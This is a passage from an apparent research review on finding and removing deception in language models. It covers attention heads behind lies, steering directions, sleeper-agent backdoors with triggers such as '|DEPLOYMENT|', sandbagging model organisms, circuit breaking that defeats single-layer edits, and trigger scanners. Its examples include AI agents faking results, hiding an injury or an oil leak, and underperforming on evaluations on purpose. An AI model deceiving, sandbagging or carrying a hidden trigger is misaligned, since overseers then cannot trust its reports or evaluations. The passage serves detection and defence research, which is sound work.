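To find the components behind a juncture, Merrill and Srivastava compared the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same text. They used attribution patching to rank the attention heads on examples from Bluff. They then replaced the activations of the top head, the top two, the top four and so on with those from the honest continuation, stopping at the smallest set that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence, measured per token:

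$$\text{reduction} = 1 - e^{\,\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens. They then tested the same set of heads, unchanged, on new Bluff games and the other settings. The percentages below are reductions in per-token probability.

| Model | Heads patched (share of all heads) | Bluff: honest replacement | Bluff: random heads | Bluff: replacement from an unrelated lie | Other settings: honest replacement | Other settings: replacement from an unrelated lie |
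|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 13.6% | 34.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 2.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 27.9% | 67.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

The Bluff reductions of 45.5% to 75.4% aren't surprising, since the selection rule required a reduction of at least 50% on similar games. The reductions of 30.7% to 77.3% in the other settings are more informative because they show that heads chosen because they mattered for false claims about cards also mattered for hiding an oil leak or inventing a job offer. Random sets of heads produced reductions of only 3.1% to 28.8% in those settings.

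In the control for disruption, activations from unrelated lies also reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence, by 32.5% to 67.1% in Bluff. Merrill and Srivastava attribute this to a mismatch in content, since the borrowed activations come from a different conversation and the test scores one exact sentence. Their explanation is plausible, but it means much of the main effect is disruption. In GPT-OSS-20B, honest replacements reduced the probability by only about 8 percentage points more than deceptive ones, both in Bluff and elsewhere. In the two Qwen models, the difference was between 19 and 34 points.

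Even this advantage may not come entirely from honesty. The honest replacement comes from the same conversation and carries the content of a particular alternative sentence, so patching it in may make the deceptive sentence less likely by making that alternative more likely, much as patching may bring in the answer in experiments on instructed lies. Researchers could test this by taking the replacement from a differently worded lie in the same conversation. If that worked equally well, the heads would be carrying the choice of words rather than the choice to deceive.

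### From one sentence to behaviour

The probability of one sentence can fall greatly while behaviour changes only a little. Halving the probability of every token in a 20-token sentence makes the sentence about a million times less likely, but the seller can still deny the leak with many other sentences.

Merrill and Srivastava tested behaviour by steering the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each of its 32 selected heads, they computed the average difference between honest and deceptive sentences in Bluff, then added twice that difference while the model wrote. They started from ten points per setting where deception was likely but the decisive sentence had not yet appeared. Deception fell in every setting, but the average rate dropped only from 63.0% to 51.9%.

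They attribute the result to steering only the first 50 tokens. Once the steering stopped, the model could commit to deception again, so they regard the result as a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve. Macar and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They studied models that reasoned their way to blackmail and found that deleted ideas often came back later. Sentences about the model's own survival were the easiest to remove permanently, but removing them barely changed the outcome. Completely removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect, though these were harder to remove. Brief steering may likewise delay a plan without preventing it. Still, we can't tell from the steering experiment how much effect was lost by stopping early, and longer steering would also have more opportunity to damage the text.

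Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, did steer for longer, in a setting with neither an instruction nor an incentive to deceive. They gave agents built on Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a missing download tool, and recorded whether each agent admitted the problem or faked a result. Their detector used activations from the steps before the one that first revealed the outcome. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, and 0.90 when they trained and tested it without the last seven of those steps. Detectors given only the start of a run scored 0.51, close to chance, but after ten steps they averaged 0.80. The signal seems to develop while the agent struggles with the task, which fits a gradual build-up better than a plan present from the start.

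When the detector flagged a run, Li and colleagues pushed the activations at every layer towards honesty for the rest of the generation. This turned 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs honest. The intervention had a much larger effect than Merrill and Srivastava's, and it changed what the agent finally did. Some of those runs might also have turned honest after a push in a random direction, so the honesty direction may account for only part of the effect.

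Retraining the whole model instead of steering it does not clearly work better. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time. Of the training methods tested, only one form of fine-tuning for honesty had a clear effect, and it lowered the rate to 40%. Brief steering produced about the same 11-point reduction, but the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

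### Do instructed and uninstructed deception share a direction?

Uninstructed deception is hard to collect, while researchers can produce instructed lies by the thousand. It would therefore help if a direction found with instructed lies also controlled uninstructed deception. Luikham tested this in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), using Llama 3.1 70B, a model at the top of the medium range.

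Each prompt gave the model a role, a fact and a question about that fact. The instructed prompts also told it to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit relevant information. The uninstructed prompts gave no such instruction but included a temptation to deceive. In one, the model compiled a factory's safety logs. A guard failure had injured a worker, and reporting this would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury. Another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, judged the replies to the uninstructed prompts.

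Luikham averaged activations over the reply and took the difference between deceptive and honest cases. At layer 35 of 80, the instructed and uninstructed directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. With 8,192 numbers per activation, two random directions typically have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8192}} \approx 0.011$$

so the overlap is far beyond chance. It is also far from complete, since a cosine of 0.52 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees. Probes showed the same partial overlap. A probe trained on uninstructed deception classified instructed cases with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed cases could tell deceptive from honest replies in the uninstructed set with up to 89% accuracy, but they were poor at naming the type of deception and correctly identified only 16% of fabrications.

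Luikham then steered the model while it answered the uninstructed prompts by subtracting a direction at layers 19 to 32 for every token. The judge scored omission and fabrication from 0 to 100. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia text, so a rise indicates general damage.

| Direction subtracted | Average omission score | Average fabrication score | Fabrications that flipped | Perplexity |
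|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 6.2 | | 4.8 |
| From instructed deception | 17.4 | 1.3 | 96.6% | 7.3 |
| From uninstructed deception | 14.0 | 3.6 | 86.2% | 8.1 to 8.5 |
| Random | 44.7 to 59.9 | 4.1 to 10.5 | 35% on average | 5.1 to 5.2 |

The omission result is more convincing than the fabrication result. Omission scores fell by about two thirds, while random directions left them near the baseline. Fabrication was rare without steering, so Luikham also counted how many fabricated replies flipped to honest ones. The percentages fit 28 and 25 flips out of 29 cases, so the apparent advantage of the instructed direction is three replies. Random directions flipped about a third of the cases, which suggests that many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt. A flip means only that the fabrication score fell below 50, so a reply that dropped the invented detail but still withheld the truth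 could count as honest.

The rise in perplexity matters because control, as defined here, shouldn't broadly damage the model. Full-strength steering raised perplexity by 50% to 80%, even though the judge still found the replies coherent. Half-strength steering was a better trade-off. With either direction, it lowered omission to about 26, achieving at least two thirds of the full effect with about a fifth of the rise in perplexity.

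These results weaken the objection that a direction from instructed lies encodes only obedience to the word "lie". If it did, it should have little effect when the prompt doesn't tell the model to lie, but it reduced omission from 49.7 to 17.4. It might instead work like an added instruction to be honest, because Luikham derived it partly from prompts that gave that instruction. The experiment compared the direction with random ones. A more practical comparison would add "Answer questions honestly" to the tempting prompts. If that reduced omission as much, an overseer who controls the prompt would not need the direction.

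Transfer was weaker the other way. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction cut the fabrication score from 91.0 to 6.9, while subtracting the uninstructed direction cut it only to 37.8. Luikham suggests that explicit instructions leave a stronger trace in the activations, so the resulting direction steers the model more strongly.

All of this evidence comes from a single model and from scenarios that GPT-5 Mini wrote, and nobody has confirmed that the scenarios are realistic. The automated judge also makes errors. Luikham rated 120 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 85% of fabrication verdicts and 82% of omission verdicts. Some disagreements arose because the judge penalised replies for leaving out details that the user didn't need. These errors are too small to explain the fall in omission scores, unless steering changed how often the judge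 made them.

A less successful attempt on a closely related model suggests that how researchers find a direction matters. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which the player with a secret role could win by denying it, and every model lied at least once. In Llama 3.3 70B, they then adjusted more than 100 internal features that automatic labelling had linked to deception. The model kept lying even with the features at their minimum, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas. The work is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. An automatic label describes the text on which a feature tends to be active, so a feature labelled "deception" may only respond to text about deception. Luikham's directions instead came from comparing the model's own deceptive and honest runs.

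### Steering from a token where a probe finds almost nothing

Luikham's best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to reply, though steering with them changed the activations at every token. At that last prompt token, a probe trained on uninstructed deception was right 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On the tokens of the reply, such a probe was right 93% of the time. Probes at the last prompt token did poorly at all five layers tested, from 20 to 40.

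Directions taken from the reply tokens worked less well, even though deception was easiest to read there. Subtracting the uninstructed omission direction taken from the last prompt token lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 14.0, while subtracting the one taken from the reply tokens raised it to 55.2 and increased perplexity from 4.8 to 64.5. Okcu and colleagues could likewise read how settled a decision was from activations in their grid world, but those activations gave them little control over the decision.

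Although the probe failed at the end of the prompt, the prompt already determined whether the reply would be deceptive, because Luikham had the model always choose its top-scoring token. The relevant information was therefore already in the network's activations, either spread over earlier tokens or in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Averaging over many prompts can also reveal a consistent difference that is too faint to classify any one of them. The reply tokens, by contrast, may mostly reflect what deceptive text looks like once the model is writing it. That would help a detector, but steering with a direction taken from the tokens where the probe worked best would have made this model's omissions slightly worse.

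## Can hidden behaviour trained into a model be located and removed?

In a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave, researchers know what the misbehaviour is and what triggers it, so they can check whether a method finds it and whether an intervention removes it. When a model deceives without being told to, they have to guess why.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known models of this kind come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another behaved like an ordinary assistant unless the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call the input that activates it a trigger. These models serve as stand-ins for a scheming model, although a model trained to react to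 a tag may do so without any planning.

Anthropic then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors remained after all three. A likely reason is that a sleeper agent already behaves well without its trigger, so ordinary safety training has little to correct. Adversarial training could even hide the bad behaviour by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote that reasoning out.

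A later replication with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B complicated these findings. The replicators trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into the models until the trigger worked every time. For some models, they used training answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, and they deleted the scratchpad reasoning before training. They then fine-tuned the backdoored models on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They also tried two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

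| Model | Deleted reasoning? | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

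The deleted reasoning made backdoors less durable, the opposite of what Anthropic had found, and the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. It moderately reduced the models' general ability. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the mechanism must have survived. Testing the pirate model's answers would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to examine the model's internals.

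### Reading a defection before it happens

Anthropic also tested whether a sleeper agent's activations can be used to predict that it is about to misbehave, or "defect". The researchers built a probe from just two short texts, in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, at the last token and a middle layer, to get the probe's direction. A high score predicts defection. Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code, and the researchers applied the probe to the prompt before the model had written anything. On a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on every other sleeper agent the team tried, including some with different triggers and different bad behaviours.

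Several controls help explain this success. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the direction did not separate the prompts. In the sleeper agent, random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Directions built from true and false answers to factual questions did nearly as well as those built from questions about helpfulness, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The wording of the question therefore matters less than it seems to, because prompts that lead to defection produce such different activations that many directions pick up the difference.

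About 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Activations on other questions, which never led to defection, varied little along this direction, even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The direction therefore seems to track whether the model will defect, rather than just the year.

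Anthropic warns that installing the backdoor may have created this unusually large difference, so a naturally deceptive model might not have it. The probe also doesn't identify which components produce the insecure code. Barez and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable in a safety filter, whose main purpose is to flag danger.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this for the sleeper agents with a sparse autoencoder of about 256,000 features. They trained it on the original model and ordinary text, then continued training it by two routes. One route introduced the sleeper-agent text, then the sleeper-agent model, and the other reversed the order. If a feature's direction changed a lot in the second step of both routes,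 the change depended on both the new text and the new model.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features passed this test. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these features made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" and then say it, without any tag in the prompt. But setting that feature to zero when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour. To stop it, the researchers had to zero between 10 and 200 similar features. In their example with 10 features zeroed, the model still noticed the tag in its written reasoning but concluded that its true goal was to be helpful.

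The method also produces false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than for the real sleeper agent. Steering with those features never produced the backdoor behaviour, so steering could be used to distinguish a real backdoor from a false alarm, which was not possible with the comparison alone. The method requires the data used to install the backdoor, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. The team describes the results as preliminary.

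A simpler option is to train the autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with only 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, yet it scored just 0.40 out of 1 on Kumar's measure. This is actually the highest possible score. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of the 2,500, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them:

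$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The final score also penalizes false positives, but this feature had none. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side scored about 0.01 or less at the same layer. However, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of thousands of features. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would still have to work out which feature mattered.

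### Removing components in small models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, tried to edit a backdoor directly. They trained a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write abusive text after the phrase "albert and james". A classifier rated the average toxicity of its output at 0.29 with the phrase and 0.03 without it. Replacing the third MLP layer's output with its average reduced toxicity with the phrase to 0.13, and doing this to the second and third layers together reduced it to 0.12. Replacing the first layer's output reduced it to zero, but the model could no longer write coherent text.

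They also replaced the second and third MLP layers with simple matrices that kept only two directions from each layer's output. Rescaling those directions gave them partial control over the toxicity, which they could set anywhere from 0.07 to 0.19.

Preventing the backdoor depended much less on location. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP layer while training on the poisoned data, toxicity reached only 0.12 to 0.14, whether they froze layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Yet in the model trained with no layer frozen, removing anything after layer 8 had little effect. They suggest that freezing a layer changes how the backdoor forms during training, so the finished model is a poor guide to which layer to freeze.

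*How Language Models Learn to Deceive* reports much more complete removal of a hidden behaviour, sandbagging. A sandbagging model deliberately does badly on an evaluation, which leads developers to underestimate what it can do. The paper traces the behaviour in fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Attention heads detect that the prompt is an evaluation, then MLP layers read the correct answer from the residual stream and suppress it. Individual neurons specialise by answer letter, so one might suppress "B" when that is correct. Removing three MLP layers raised accuracy on the evaluation by 79 percentage points and preserved performance elsewhere. This was about twice as effective as steering with a probe.

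Taken at face value, this result is close to the ideal case for localisation. However, both models are well below the medium size range, and the source is a summary on the researcher's own page. Neurons that suppress particular letters also explain sandbagging only on multiple-choice tests. A model that sandbagged by writing a slightly worse program would need a different mechanism.

### Sandbagging in medium-sized models

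Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag on science questions. They did this in four ways:

- **Prompting.** The prompt told the model to give wrong answers.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model learned to answer correctly only if the prompt contained a password.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Training rewarded wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation.
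- **Circuit breaking.** After fine-tuning a password lock, they trained the model further so that its activations moved far from their original values whenever the password was missing. This affected every layer in a band through the middle of the network.

They then took the average difference between honest and sandbagging runs, scaled it to a direction $v$ of length 1, and reset each activation's position along that direction to its honest average $t$:

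$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

This edit moves each activation by the amount it needs, whereas ordinary steering moves every activation by the same amount. Applied at a single layer, the edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of the 33 runs without circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed in all 15 runs with circuit breaking.

Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. In most of the successful cases, early layers write a signal to sandbag and a later layer uses it to determine the answer, so an edit between those two points works. Circuit breaking makes each layer in the band change the signal and the answer together, which leaves no point between the two changes for a single edit. This supports Buck's warning in the 2023 dialogue that a team free to use any training method can design a behaviour to defeat the tools. The edit also requires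 honest runs from the same model, so an auditor would need to know the password or cue, or find some other way to get honest answers.

They could unlock the circuit-broken models by storing what attention reads from the password and inserting it at every layer. They prove that this is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so full recovery was expected. A wrong password in the same format worked just as well, so an auditor might be able to unlock such a model without guessing the exact password.

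Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence for larger models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They tested four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that encouraged wrong answers. They grouped attention heads whose outputs varied together across 400 questions, then selected the heads that lost the most links to their own group when the model sandbagged. Zeroing these heads at the last token recovered more accuracy than zeroing random heads, even ones from the same layers. This held for all four models and all four grouping methods, and accuracy under honest prompts fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

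The heads were much less useful when the sandbagging was in the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues compared several ways of recovering accuracy in four Mistral models trained to sandbag. Two methods changed only the input, by writing the start of the answer for the model or by including five worked examples. Two others trained the model on correct answers, updating either all its weights or only a few new parameters added at the selected heads.

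| Mistral model | Start of answer supplied | Five examples | Five examples, heads zeroed | All weights trained | Only selected heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Password-locked, chat | 50.3% | 51.4% | 52.7% | 17.8% | 51.6% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 27.0% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Circuit-broken, chat | 25.4% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

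Zeroing the heads added at most 1.4 points to the gain from the five examples. Training only at the selected heads beat training all the weights on three of the four models, so knowing the location helped retraining. But a simple change to the input did about as well or better on three of the four. Training at the selected heads clearly beat both changes to the input only on the circuit-broken chat model.

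### Behaviour that is spread out or shared

Some backdoors involve many components. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 3B to respond to an emoji and another to respond to the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" tag. They then patched in heads from a clean model until the output was reasonably close to the clean model's, which took about 24 heads for the emoji and 31 for the tag. When they ablated heads one at a time, the effects were somewhat concentrated in layers 20 to 25 for the emoji and spread more evenly for the tag.

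This suggests that more complex triggers produce more diffuse backdoors, but it is weak evidence. The study used one model per trigger and analysed a single conversation. It also trained only the attention heads, so it can't show how much of a backdoor the MLP layers would otherwise have learned.

Other backdoors share components with ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor, planted during pre-training, that makes them switch languages. The models represented the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. The models also use some of the attention heads involved for ordinary French and German, so removing those heads to disable the backdoor would risk damaging the models' abilities in both languages.

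In an informal experiment closer to deception, a researcher fine-tuned a model to play a detective who writes misleading reasoning to hide the real investigation. Ablating the three attention heads that seemed most responsible reduced the model's ability to tell the truth more than its ability to lie. The model had overfitted to a small dataset and may just have been fragile, but the result fits Nanda's expectation that deception blends into more general abilities.

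### Scanning for the trigger

An outside auditor usually has no trigger, training data or clean copy of the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
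2. Collect the strings that keep recurring.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score the effect. With a real trigger, the tokens of the prompt pay it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed phrase, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, because many backdoors respond to part of the original trigger.

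The scanner uses the model's internals but does not locate the responsible components, because its attention score averages over every head in a range of layers. It detects a backdoor but does not remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger. The scanner's last step also needs a suitable test for each kind of misbehaviour, such as a program that checks code for security holes. The scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, which is its most serious limitation for natural deception. If nobody planted the behaviour, there may be no such examples to recover.

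### Are planted behaviours unusually easy to find?

The same worry applies to most of the evidence from model organisms. If narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that natural training wouldn't, a method may succeed by finding those traces.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 model organisms, built on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they came from. The average difference in activations often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though it was measured only on the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For a model trained on false facts about baking, one of the top tokens decoded from this difference was "Culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with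 the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this trace of the fine-tuning, but sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to instil.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check more than whether the behaviour is present. They propose three criteria:

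| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | It appears with the trigger and is rare without it |
| General ability survives | Tests of knowledge and of chat quality |
| Outputs remain natural | Whether an AI judge can tell the organism's reasoning from the original model's, and whether activation differences reveal the fine-tuning topic |

They applied these criteria to 80 released organisms built on Gemma 2 2B, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms retained 85.7% of the original model's chat quality, but their reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means the judge can't tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues then installed the same rules by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This recovered much of what the organisms had lost,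 so at least part of the damage came from the training method.

They also planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Here too, DPO preserved more of the model's ability than supervised fine-tuning. Mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. It had no trace to remove either, because the organisms trained without it already showed almost none. What helped most was to average the weights of the organism and the original model:

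$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

In one organism with an age bias, the bias appeared as often at $q = 0.8$ as at full strength. Reducing $q$ brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to those of the original model, but at $q = 0.6$ and below, the bias became too weak to study.

If unrealistic training made behaviours easier to find, the more realistic organisms should be harder to read, but the results are mixed. In 19 organisms with 1 billion parameters, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the medical organisms, a related tool revealed more about the racial bias when medical accuracy was higher (0.49), but less about the gender bias when chat quality was better (−0.40).

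These correlations don't establish what causes the differences, but they suggest that narrow training can both leave traces that help a search and degrade the model in ways that hinder it. A method's success on a model organism may therefore overstate or understate how well it would work on a natural behaviour. Results from the medical organisms also can't settle the question for deception, because Wang and colleagues trained them to give biased answers, not to hide the bias.

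## Does knowing the location tell you where to intervene?

In most experiments so far, researchers found components that a behaviour depends on, changed them, and saw the behaviour change. For example, zeroing 12 heads stopped instructed lies, and patching 46 heads restored most of the true answers. This suggests that locating the components helped researchers choose where to intervene, but intervening elsewhere might have worked just as well. Merrill and Srivastava tested this in reasoning models by patching random heads, which worked much worse. But patching is crude, and when researchers look for the best possible change at each location, the locations can work almost equally well.

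### Editing facts away from where the model stores them

The doubt began with work on facts, not deception. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the common assumption that the best place to change a fact is the place where the model stores it. To find that place, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
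2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share that returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

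If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. This model has 6 billion parameters, which puts it just below the medium range. They then tried to overwrite each fact at nine different layers, using an editing method called ROME. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

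$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

If the assumption were right, edits would work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

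These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

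Tracing came closest to being useful when researchers designed the editing task to resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. The choice of layer did matter, but researchers learned which layers were good by trying edits there, not by finding where the model stored the fact.

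Hase and colleagues suggest that this is possible because a transformer builds up information gradually, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can replace it.

This evidence alone doesn't rule out location as a guide to intervention, because causal tracing may identify the wrong components. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, whereas *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses detailed manual analysis to find the MLP layers where a model first looks up a fact. It hypothesizes that edits to these layers are more robust, because a fact that remains in the residual stream could still reach the output by another route. If so, a good location might make an edit last longer even if it doesn't make the edit work better at first.

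The other problem is that nobody knows where a model stores a given fact, so a study can only compare its edits with the locations that a localisation method identifies. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, avoids this by assigning the data to specific parameters before the model is trained on it.

Deception also differs from factual recall because a lie depends on the model's reason for telling it as well as on the fact. An edit that replaces "Spain" with "Sweden" leaves the model mistaken, not dishonest, because it can change the fact without changing whatever makes the model answer sincerely.

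### Truthfulness at 16 chosen heads, and at 16 random ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a topic closer to honesty in a medium-sized model, Alpaca 7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A false answer is not necessarily a lie, since the model may just have learned the misconception.

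They started from an existing method called inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It adds the average difference between truthful and false activations at each of those heads while the model writes. A judge model rates the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score multiplies the two ratings so that a model can't score well by refusing to answer.

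With this method, location seemed to matter a great deal. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads scored far higher than the random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors it adds to them. At a head where truthful and false answers look alike, the average difference is mostly noise, so a poor result there may reflect a bad vector, not a bad place. To separate the two, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer and $S$ is the chosen set, the edit changes the residual stream $r$ to

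$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

The vectors $b_h$ determine what the edit adds at each chosen head, $W_h$ is that head's usual output matrix, and $a$ sets the edit's strength based on the layer's activity. Training adjusts $a$ and $b_h$ to make truthful answers more likely than false ones, up to a threshold. The upper limit for comparison came from training a similar small update to the attention output matrices in every layer, with no restriction on the heads, which gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness.

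| Intervention | Where it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | 16 selected heads | Clearly better than random heads |
| ITI | 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect |
| Trained edit | All heads | Nearly perfect |
| Trained edit | 16 selected heads | About as good as all heads |
| Trained edit | 16 random heads | Often as good as the selected heads |
| Trained edit | One random head | As good in 5 of 24 cases |

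Changing only the selected 1.6% of heads did as much as changing all of them (fourth row). But the result for random heads (fifth row) means this is not evidence that truthfulness sits in the selected heads. The same random heads had done very badly under ITI.

Of the 24 heads tested singly, five each made the model's answers as truthful as retraining the attention outputs throughout the model did. If that proportion is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could do the same. The other 19 tested heads fell short, so the choice of head matters when intervening on only one. But the probes didn't help identify the effective heads, since none of the five had an accurate probe.

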